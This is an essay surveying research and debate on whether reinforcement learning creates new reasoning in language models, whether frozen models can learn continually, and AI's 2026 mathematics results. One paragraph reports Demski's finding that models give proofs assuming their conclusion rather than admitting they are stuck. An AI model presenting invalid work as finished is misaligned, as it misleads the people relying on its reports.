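In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested these ideas on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. RL raised the first-attempt success rate of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Karan and Du's method gave no consistent gain on these problems. On the easier problems that Karan and Du had used, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain, across three models. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues used a baseline in which the base models already favoured likelier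 tokens. But RL evidently does more than make a model favour outputs that were already likely.

They then let the base model write, and stepped in only where its preferred next token differed from the RL version's. At those places, about 4% of the tokens, they used the RL version's choice. This hybrid recovered about 90% of the gain. A larger run gave these results:

| Share of AIME problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
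|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the base model matches the RL version, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The hybrid solves more problems than the RL version, which suggests that RL's choices help more than the RL model's own score shows. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

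Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL version always did, alone recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at places where the RL version often did cut its success rate from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL version had apparently learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule couldn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish whether RL creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacked.

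Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, had reached a similar conclusion by looking inside the networks. They found between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning move in each trained model, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each move, they worked out an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that triggers it, and they used the trained model only to decide which move to trigger and when. In four models trained purely with RL, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, with adjustments to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Picking the moves at random closed 20% to 28%.

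The same procedure closed only 11% of the gap in four other models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already knows, while imitation can teach it new ones. They acknowledge that their procedure may simply work less well on the models trained by imitation. Byrnes takes their view of RL as his default picture of what RLVR does.

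The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with RL. So the experiment shows that imitation is a good way to pass on new moves, but not that people invented those moves. Byrnes would probably agree, since he says elsewhere in his essay that when one company's model imitates reasoning that another company's model developed through RLVR, the result should count as RL.

All these experiments used fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and the newest experiments used some of the smallest. For this reason, Byrnes warns against relying on the older ones. A better test would be to give a leading 2026 model, as it was before RLVR, a thousand attempts at a current benchmark. One of his readers asked whether anyone had done this.

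### Twenty steps in a row

The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. They trained a model with RL for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. They concluded that RL can discover solutions "entirely absent in base models". Byrnes is open to this but thinks they didn't prove it.

Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.1²⁰, or once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An experimenter would see the model go from complete failure to frequent success, even though the base model could already take each step some of the time.

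Some of the gains from long RL training may come simply from learning to format answers correctly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large improvements in a model with 1.5 billion weights, including 15.7% on mathematics and 25.9% on hard science questions. But before this training, the model also did badly on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles, partly because it formatted its answers wrongly, and it learned the right format fairly easily.

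Whether the 20-step success counts as a new ability depends on why one asks. Someone deciding whether to give the model a job should count it as new, since the model can now do something it never could before, but someone asking where the model's knowledge came from could fairly disagree. Giving the base model the first seven correct steps and counting how often it takes the correct eighth could help with the second question. One time in ten would mean that RL has made a known step reliable, while one time in a billion would mean that RL has found a new step.

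But Byrnes's standard is so demanding that many human achievements would fail it too. Each step of a long proof may be one that a good student would take at least one time in ten, and we still give the mathematician credit for the proof.

Byrnes's example also raises the question of how RL could have learned the task. A model that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts in practice never gets a reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits, and argues that a planned sequence of problems can get past them. The model would solve a two-step version one time in a hundred, which is often enough to learn from, and improving its odds on each step would then make longer versions learnable.

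He also divides the credit another way, counting each doubling of the probability of success as one bit. If random typing would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%, then imitation supplies 322 bits and RL about 10. RL gets 3% of the credit, some 300 times its share in the first calculation. In the 20-step example, RL supplies 65 bits, although random typing would be a far worse starting point there too. Imitation gets more credit than RL by every one of these counts, but mostly because it is credited with the model's ability to write sentences at all.

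### What would follow

If Byrnes is right, language models should do best where they have both plenty of human work to imitate and answers that a program can check, as in fixing software bugs. Some people expect checkable answers alone to be enough for models to eventually master a subject, however far it is from anything people have thought about. Byrnes thinks that is still an open question. He also expects chains of thought to stay readable for some time unless companies change how they train models, and he thinks imitation is what keeps a model's motives fairly human.

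Ord expects progress to become narrower because RL improves what companies choose to train, whereas pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind and gave each new model abilities that surprised even its makers. Further gains from RL may also take a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations takes a million-fold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

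None of this limits how capable language models can become. Nearly everything a mathematician knows also came from other people, and one who added 0.01% to the subject would have had a distinguished career. The proportions could also change, since companies keep spending more on RL. Even if Millidge is right that RL can only slightly extend what a model can already do, each extension may make new tasks possible, and the model's solutions can become examples for the next model to imitate. Byrnes expects this process to stop well short of AGI, but his reasons concern whether a language model can keep learning new concepts, and he could be right or wrong about that regardless of where its present abilities came from.

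## Can a language model go on learning?

A person who works on a subject for years can develop ways of thinking about it that nobody taught them. A language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, and Byrnes doubts that anything the model reads or writes afterwards can make up for this. In March 2026 he argued that a model can't gain the ability to keep learning by imitating someone who has it.

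He means continual learning, the lasting growth of understanding through experience. His examples are a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, AlphaZero (a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself), and the human brain. Each has some way of choosing what to do next and a rule that permanently improves how it chooses. The Atari program starts by playing randomly and gets better the longer it runs, without an expert to copy.

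Byrnes complains that people who discuss language models often treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a chatbot with saved notes to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Better notes and longer context windows would help a chatbot keep track of information. But Byrnes says no system of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would spend becoming a world expert.

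One reader asked why a model that saves facts in a database and looks them up later doesn't count as learning. Byrnes replied by imagining Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who is given a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a safety rule about pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would have to study optics for years before he could use the database.

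### Imitating a learner

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the Atari program's moves at every stage of its learning, from random play to skill. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by predicting one move after another. If the original program kept running, it would keep improving and find new strategies. Byrnes says the transformer wouldn't, even with a context window that held ten million moves.

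Byrnes thinks people miss this because they mix up two learning processes: the transformer's own training and the learning it is meant to imitate. The transformer's weights change only during its training. After that, it would have to reproduce, using only its temporary calculations, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program until it found the learner's own. A real transformer can only imitate the learner as well as its fixed weights allow. In practice, according to Byrnes, the only way to know what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, which means running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

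This claim is narrow, and Byrnes warned readers not to conclude from it that language models are dumb or can't reach superintelligence. He does believe they can't reach it, but that conclusion depends on other claims. When a reader pointed out that companies also train their models with RL, he admitted that he had been a bit sloppy and listed several beliefs separately. He thinks RL can't teach a frozen model to keep learning either. He also thinks a model can't work fluently with a large set of new concepts that exist only in its context window, and that language models cut off from people couldn't invent useful concepts and train themselves on them, though he left this last belief out of the March argument.

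Some researchers report that frozen models can learn to learn after training on records of other programs learning. Byrnes considers these papers misleading. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game and then win on your second attempt, you have learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. As a test, he suggested ending the records well before the recorded program reaches its best play and seeing whether the model goes on to surpass everything it was shown. A reader thought one paper had a graph of this, but agreed after discussion that he had misread it. He still thought, less confidently than before, that other results in the paper might count.

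Another reader built a small counterexample. In a standard problem, a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, and a well-known strategy favours machines that have paid well or that the player has hardly tried. The reader trained a network to imitate this strategy over 50 pulls, and the network went on learning successfully until the 100th. So a frozen network can imitate some kinds of learning beyond the length it was trained on. But this strategy requires only a count and an average for each machine, whereas the Atari program's learning changes a whole neural network. The example suggests that the limit, if there is one, depends on how much the learner has to change.

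Someone also worried that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out language models doing programming tasks that take a person eight hours, since people learn their way around unfamiliar code as they work. Byrnes doesn't count a language model's success at such tasks as learning. He says a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he reckons would take 100 years of reading day and night, could do them by recombining what they already knew. This may be right, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can describe any success in a well-documented field as recombination.

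### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes has a thought experiment that would get around this. He imagines training a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it. He would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window, and ask it tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or ask it to take the subject further. He strongly predicts that it would fail.

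Linear algebra suits his purpose because its concepts depend on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A textbook might explain that multiplying a matrix by an "elementary matrix" has the same effect as a "row operation", but someone who doesn't know any of these terms learns only that one unfamiliar thing is related to two others.

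A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but after some weeks she could understand that sentence, because her brain had changed. Byrnes thinks her notes matter much less than this change. If she could send them back in time to herself before she started, she would still need weeks to learn the subject. For the same reason, he doesn't think it would help the model to have the notebooks of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the 1800s.

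Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with large private codebases whose connections appear nowhere on the internet. Both are consistent with his view, but also with models learning new concepts slowly and badly, which is a much weaker limitation than being unable to learn them.

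### One pass through the layers

He attributes the expected failure to the number of steps a transformer can take in a row. A transformer is a stack of layers, or stages of calculation. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers.

At any position in the text, a layer works from what the layer below produced there and at earlier positions. The model stores these results, called activations, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. But results only move upwards. Layer 8 at the 72nd token can use what layer 7 computed at the 12th, but layer 4 can't.

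Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 layers and needs 10 of them to form one unfamiliar concept out of others. Layers 1 to 10 might work out what a vector is, layers 11 to 20 what a matrix is, and layers 21 to 30 what it means to multiply two matrices. The model could then stack at most ten new concepts, however many textbooks were in its context window. It can process many sentences at once, but that doesn't help when each concept depends on the one before. A concept learned in training needs far fewer layers, because the model's lowest layers can already recognise it.

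One reader stated the limit more generally, arguing that a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most about *D* steps of learning in a pass, however long its context window, because each step depends on the one before. The reader concluded that the problem lies with transformers, not imitation. That seems right, and it fits Byrnes's view that RL wouldn't help either.

The main reply came from a reader who thinks ordinary language models might learn continually if companies keep scaling them up. Each token a model writes becomes input to its first layer, so with 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the model can take up to a million steps in a row. It could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and read that explanation on later passes. The early layers might then build a compact representation of the concept at the full stop that ends the explanation, and later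 passes could use this stored activation in much the same way as updated weights.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that whatever the model writes only makes the textbook longer. Each new pass has to make sense of all of it, starting again from the bottom layer. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

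A language model can pass very little information from its top layers back to its bottom ones. Each token carries only about 16 bits, so the model has to write out its results in words that its lower layers can use. This works well for long multiplication, where every intermediate result is a number and the model has already learned to use numbers. It could also work for some linear algebra, because a vector can be written as a list of numbers and a matrix as a table of them. A model could answer some questions by translating every term back into arithmetic.

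The translations soon become enormous, though. If every concept rests on three simpler ones, a concept ten levels up unpacks into 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) basic ones. Byrnes accepts that a model can in principle follow any procedure this way without understanding it, but he doesn't think doing so is realistic.

His opponent was a little less confident than before, but still thought a good enough explanation might exist for some model in the near future. RL could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, including analogies no person would think of. The model could write several, detect when one wasn't helping, and try another. This would be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human history of linear algebra, which consists mostly of a handful of important contributions.

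Byrnes makes the stronger case about how transformers work, but "no possible text" is a very strong claim, and he hasn't proved it. He also exaggerates in saying that the model looks at everything "with fresh eyes", since stored activations persist from one pass to the next. Neither he nor his opponent knows whether a concept can be condensed into a few sentences that the lower layers can use. His opponent agreed that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may not teach it.

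The exchange ended on a different question, whether AIs need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research. Byrnes's opponent suggested they might not, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy discoveries left. If so, language models could stay as limited as Byrnes says and still help build whatever comes next, much as in one of Ruthenis's scenarios.

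### A century in a sealed box

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed the datacenter. If a country of human geniuses were sealed in a box for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in, he expects they would develop entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He expects this because people invented language, mathematics and science over thousands of years without anyone supplying them with training data. He predicts that language models with frozen weights would make no such advances, however long their context windows.

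Part of the difficulty is the length of the context window. One reader estimated that someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher, speaks about 10 million tokens a year. At that rate a century comes to a billion tokens, 500 to 1,000 times the windows of one to two million tokens that Transformer reported at the start of 2026. Engineers may well close that gap, but closing it wouldn't help if Byrnes is right about the layers. He allows that models might match what the human geniuses could do in one minute, since people can't learn much in a minute either.

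Another reader objected that people need data too, and that babies in a sealed box would never learn to speak. But Byrnes's box contains adults, and the language models would also go in with everything they had learned from people. Neither the models nor the geniuses could do chemistry experiments in the box, so mathematics would be the fairest subject to test them on.

The result would depend a lot on whether the models could retrain themselves. With frozen weights, the box tests what a model can do with reading and notes. If the models can train their successors on their own work, the box tests Byrnes's separate belief that a closed system of language models can't get new concepts into its own weights. A failure with frozen weights would therefore be weak evidence about models that could retrain. What Byrnes wrote in March could still be true even if the models succeeded after retraining.

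### Models that have never read the answer

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned a concept or remembered it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could identify which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation, using some pairs from the history of science and some invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes were named and 48% of the time when the names were disguised, while guessing would give 50%. Even with disguised names, it got relativity right every time, because the famous formula identifies the episode. The test had only five episodes and 60 trials in each condition, but the drop is a good reason to test models whose training data doesn't contain the answer.

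Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built talkie, the largest such model described in their *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when nobody had yet built a digital computer or written a programming language for one. Levine and colleagues put a few short Python programs into the context windows of models trained on the old text, then gave each model 100 attempts at writing new ones.

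The models trained only on text written before 1931 did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they improved slowly as they got bigger. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests it understood what it means to undo an operation, but it could have learned this from its training text.

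Byrnes would predict this result, but a weak model would do badly even if he were wrong. Much of the old text also comes from poor scans. In one comparison, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as well as one trained on text copied out by people, for the same amount of computing. Some later facts also got through the filters, so Talkie can produce a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. In April 2026 the team was training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, and estimated that it could collect enough old text for one like the original ChatGPT. Giving the model a programming textbook instead of a few examples would make the test much more like the linear algebra experiment.

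In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) removed something much smaller from the training data, the number zero. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums using the digits 1 to 9, such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The symbol 0 appeared only in answers like 10 and 20. Some of the networks had first learned English from text with the arithmetic filtered out. None of the networks could do sums involving zero, and neither could two larger models with a billion weights.

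Changing the weights helped a lot. With just 64 sums involving zero in the training data, a network that had learned English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Networks that hadn't learned English needed about twice as many examples. This seems to support Byrnes, since the networks learned the concept only when their weights changed, though Zeng and colleagues never tried the two methods his opponents rely on, which are giving the networks an explanation of zero to read and letting them write out their working.

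Other projects aim directly at discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained with RL to reason about observations that 19th-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. But its makers chose the observations, and knowing which puzzles to work on is a large part of making a discovery.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made such discoveries, and made more when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The researchers' theory also implies that a model can't make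 discoveries without also making false claims. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one false claim for every discovery. These results show that language models can find things that weren't in their training data. But a new formula is still made of familiar elements, so the results have little bearing on Byrnes's claim, which is about concepts.

### Adding a learning loop

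If frozen weights are the problem, the obvious remedy is to keep training the model. This has long been difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it knew before. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes evidence that this problem may not be fundamental. The damage seems to be worst in the last layers, while earlier layers keep much of the old information, and retraining the last layers can restore old skills fairly easily.

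One way to limit forgetting is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The publication Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and says it would take a great many to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Each subject normally needs its own training run to produce the new weights. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes a second network, trained once in advance, that reads a document and immediately produces the new weights.

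*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) reports that turning long texts into extra weights let a model find single facts hidden in them almost perfectly, even in texts more than four times as long as its context window. A reader cited this to Byrnes as evidence that language models were catching up. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't what he meant by real continual learning. He is right about this test, because Grog could also find a sentence about lasers without understanding it. A more interesting test would be to turn a textbook on an unfamiliar subject into extra weights and then ask the model for something that isn't in the book.

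Another method changes some of the model's weights as it reads. According to *Learning Long Context at Inference*, it splits a long text into chunks, predicts each one, and adjusts part of the last quarter of the network to improve its predictions. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer on long texts, but not at finding facts hidden in them, so a method can evidently be good at one kind of learning and not the other. The first three quarters of the network never change, which may leave little room to build new concepts on top of one another.

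In July 2026, researchers compared eight methods on sequences of tasks in which new subjects arrived and old facts went out of date. Methods that only rewrite a model's instructions learned each stage quickly but did worse on later tasks. Models trained to imitate better answers gained knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing old facts. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, unless the rewards were unreliable. Compressing the context made the model cheaper to run but not much better at learning. The tasks came from widely used tests, so they mostly covered things people already know, and a method could do well on all of them and still fail on linear algebra.

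Scores on such tests can also go up without the weights changing. AI Engineer's *continual learning*, a guide for people who build AI systems, notes that a model with an external memory can behave better over time even though the model itself hasn't retained anything. Byrnes's argument depends on this difference, though it hardly matters to most customers.

People disagree about how close a solution is. Transformer quotes Amodei saying continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning through weights may be closer than people assume. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, is much less impressed. He said Nested Learning, a Google design in which some layers change quickly and others slowly, probably just makes a model forget a little less. He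 thinks a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

A limited learning loop is already in commercial use. The company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its own model on data from users' sessions, as often as every five hours. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a series of models, taken as a whole, has plainly been learning from its mistakes for years. That is true, but people noticed many of the mistakes and decided what the next model should learn from them.

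Byrnes accepts that software which keeps gathering examples and updating a model's weights would be a real continual-learning algorithm, but he doesn't expect it to give language models new concepts without people's help. When a reader asked why not and mentioned a new system that seemed to make progress much as mathematicians do, Byrnes declined to argue the point, saying that time would tell. He did object to the comparison with mathematicians, because the system depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

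If a loop of this kind did work, the resulting system would be hard to classify. At first it would be a language model with an addition, because nearly everything it knew would have come from imitating people. Eventually, most of what it could do might come from its own experience, which would make it another kind of AI even if nobody had changed the transformer inside. Researchers could test how much the loop contributed by no longer supplying new human text, tasks and corrections, and seeing whether the system kept acquiring concepts.

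## Can language models have original ideas? The record so far

Experiments on whether language models can learn new concepts have mostly used small models. Evidence on the leading models comes instead from predictions and later results. In 2025 Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen each listed things they expected language models to fail at, and in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

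### What Ruthenis expected

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis argued that language models can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, problems very close to those, and little else. A person who can do one task can usually do a similar one, but models often excelled at a task and then failed badly at one like it. He thought models seemed more capable than this only because nobody has a good idea of what is in their training data.

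He considered long tasks an especially clear weakness of language models. In his account, a model understands a new task in terms of templates it has memorised. The task becomes more complicated in those terms as the work goes on, until the model can no longer follow it. Software agents at the time broke down once a program became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He thought more templates would delay the breakdown but not prevent it.

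He also thought that users supplied much of the insight they saw in models. He called this eisegesis, or reading one's own ideas into a text. Someone who brainstorms with a model follows up its good suggestions and ignores the rest. This gives the model only a few bits of guidance, but they account for most of the result, because the model by itself would pick out the good ideas no more often than chance. He noted that in one reported discovery by an AI, the scientists had chosen a problem that they already knew had an answer within reach, which he reckoned was 90% of the work. They had then picked the right hypothesis from the several that the model offered.

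Ruthenis added that if language models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the crude agent programs of early 2023 would have revealed it, and companies wouldn't have needed more and more elaborate training and scaffolding. This is his weakest argument, since many abilities show only after practice.

His main forecasts were:

- Each new GPT model, up to GPT-6, would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores.
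- Reinforcement learning would make models reliable at particular tasks, but the gains wouldn't carry over to work that is hard to check.
- Models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though it might take years.
- Much longer chains of thought probably wouldn't lead to AI solving mathematics as a whole.
- Reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.
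- In the 2030s language models would be very useful tools, but there would be no AGI among them and no AI engineer that worked alone at ten times a person's pace.

He wrote that if AI did solve mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold.

### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In July 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published a long written exchange with Abram Demski, another researcher worried about AI. Demski began the exchange thinking that superintelligence was at least 50% likely by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen couldn't see how anyone reached that estimate.

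Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on the difference between copying an idea and originating it. He calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrived at it independently, even if someone else had it first. A child mostly works out what a chair is by dealing with chairs, then learns the word for it. A language model gets both the word and the idea from what people have written. Benson-Tilsen judges whether AI is close to AGI by whether it can gain ideas the way the child does.

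He thinks this takes several deep insights about how minds work, which evolution found through an enormous search. Evolution could favour a small genetic change whose benefit took twenty years to appear. AI developers mostly get feedback from short tasks with a clear measure of success, so he expected their systems to be oddly strong at such tasks and weak elsewhere. He also doubted that a model could learn the missing insights from text, because mathematicians publish the finished proof and almost never record the false starts, half-formed combinations, and small hunches that made them drop one approach for another.

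Benson-Tilsen agreed that language models were more general than anyone had expected, but complained that people had not also concluded that writing essays and answering exam questions takes less general intelligence than anyone had thought.

Demski agreed with a good deal of this. He had found that a model could discuss textbook category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistakes he could detect, but that it made basic errors as soon as he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the proof usually assumed what it was meant to show. But he thought better training might fix this, because the models seemed so strongly inclined to produce what people asked for that they did so even when they were stuck, instead of reporting the problem.

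Demski also pointed out that companies had twice raised the limit on what language models can do. A model that only predicts text can at best do what people can write down. Training on human preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and RLVR raises it to what a program can test, which may be far beyond human ability. Even a model that only combined existing ideas could in principle reach every conclusion that follows from what people already know, and Demski thought this alone might be dangerous.

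Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about two pieces of evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the model could sometimes write out the function. Demski saw a little creativity in this. Benson-Tilsen said the model had merely attached a label to a concept it already had. Demski also cited BabyLM, a contest to train models on about as much language as a person hears. Some of those models had reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that this level was much worse than that of current models. Demski thought this reply missed the point, because he had once expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible with so little data.

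Their most useful disagreement was about theorem-proving. Demski thought Benson-Tilsen expected models to get better at it by storing more and more patterns. Demski expected that at some point a model could improve only by inventing new abstractions in its chain of thought to make sense of the particular problem. He also worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't do yet.

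Benson-Tilsen compared the trend in AI to a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, then four, then eight. Someone who extended that trend might predict a horse-drawn carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other things to pull them.

Demski also made an argument that assumed hardly any creativity from the models. He thought a shortage of people to build and combine existing ideas had held back AI research for decades. If models did that work quickly and cheaply, people could supply the remaining ideas. But he conceded that all of this would have to happen within one or two more big changes in training, or before companies ran out of money for larger models, and he lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

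Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't independently come up with many concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as human ones, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day after training on 300 times less data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times, because he had in mind ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 130,000 tokens each, the limit would be 2.6 billion tokens, nearly 4,000 times less than Ord's figure for GPT-4.

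### The mathematics results of 2026

That same month Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether AI's recent success in a school mathematics olympiad meant that mathematics was "solved", and whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but AI proved the hypothesis sixteen months later.

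In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. At about the same time, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem of Paul Erdős's about a generalisation of prime numbers. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, had given it only the problem statement. That summer OpenAI used an early version of its next major model, Astra, to solve ten problems that nobody had made progress on for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

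Mathematicians could mostly explain these results as skilful use of existing ideas. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written in August 2026, sorted them into counterexamples to claims that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. Scientific American reported similar findings from the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems set by mathematicians. The models were good at finding obscure papers and persistently trying well-known techniques. One of them carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

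The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

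People disagree about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the two months before couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents carried it out, an astonishing achievement but not the kind Benson-Tilsen was asking about. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof, without the outside force, also using a great deal of AI.

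**3SUM and shortest paths.** In the 3SUM problem, a computer must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods took about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists widely assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest path between every two points in a network, which took about *n*³ steps for *n* points. They used both assumptions to argue that many other problems must also be hard.

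In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes both assumptions. It lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The savings have no practical use, since even for a billion numbers 3SUM takes less than 2% fewer steps, but any reduction in the exponents is enough to make the assumptions false. Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

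**The Riemann hypothesis**, posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a more general version. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines in Lean, the proof-checking language, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

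In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains unusually clearly who did what. He wrote that he and Claude combined two very different ideas in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided them to the right setting for trying the same combination on the full problem, and from there Claude far outpaced him.

Alpöge gives one example in detail. Decades ago, the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, called function fields. His argument relies on a function that vanishes many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers seem to have no equivalent, because that would require something like differentiating a whole number. The new proof gets the same effect by chaining theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into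 another. To study the primes up to about *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he says there were tens of such moments.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Alpöge's example looks more like a new connection, because Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both old. But Alpöge also mentions new ideas in the simplified problem, and says that the whole proof contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need.

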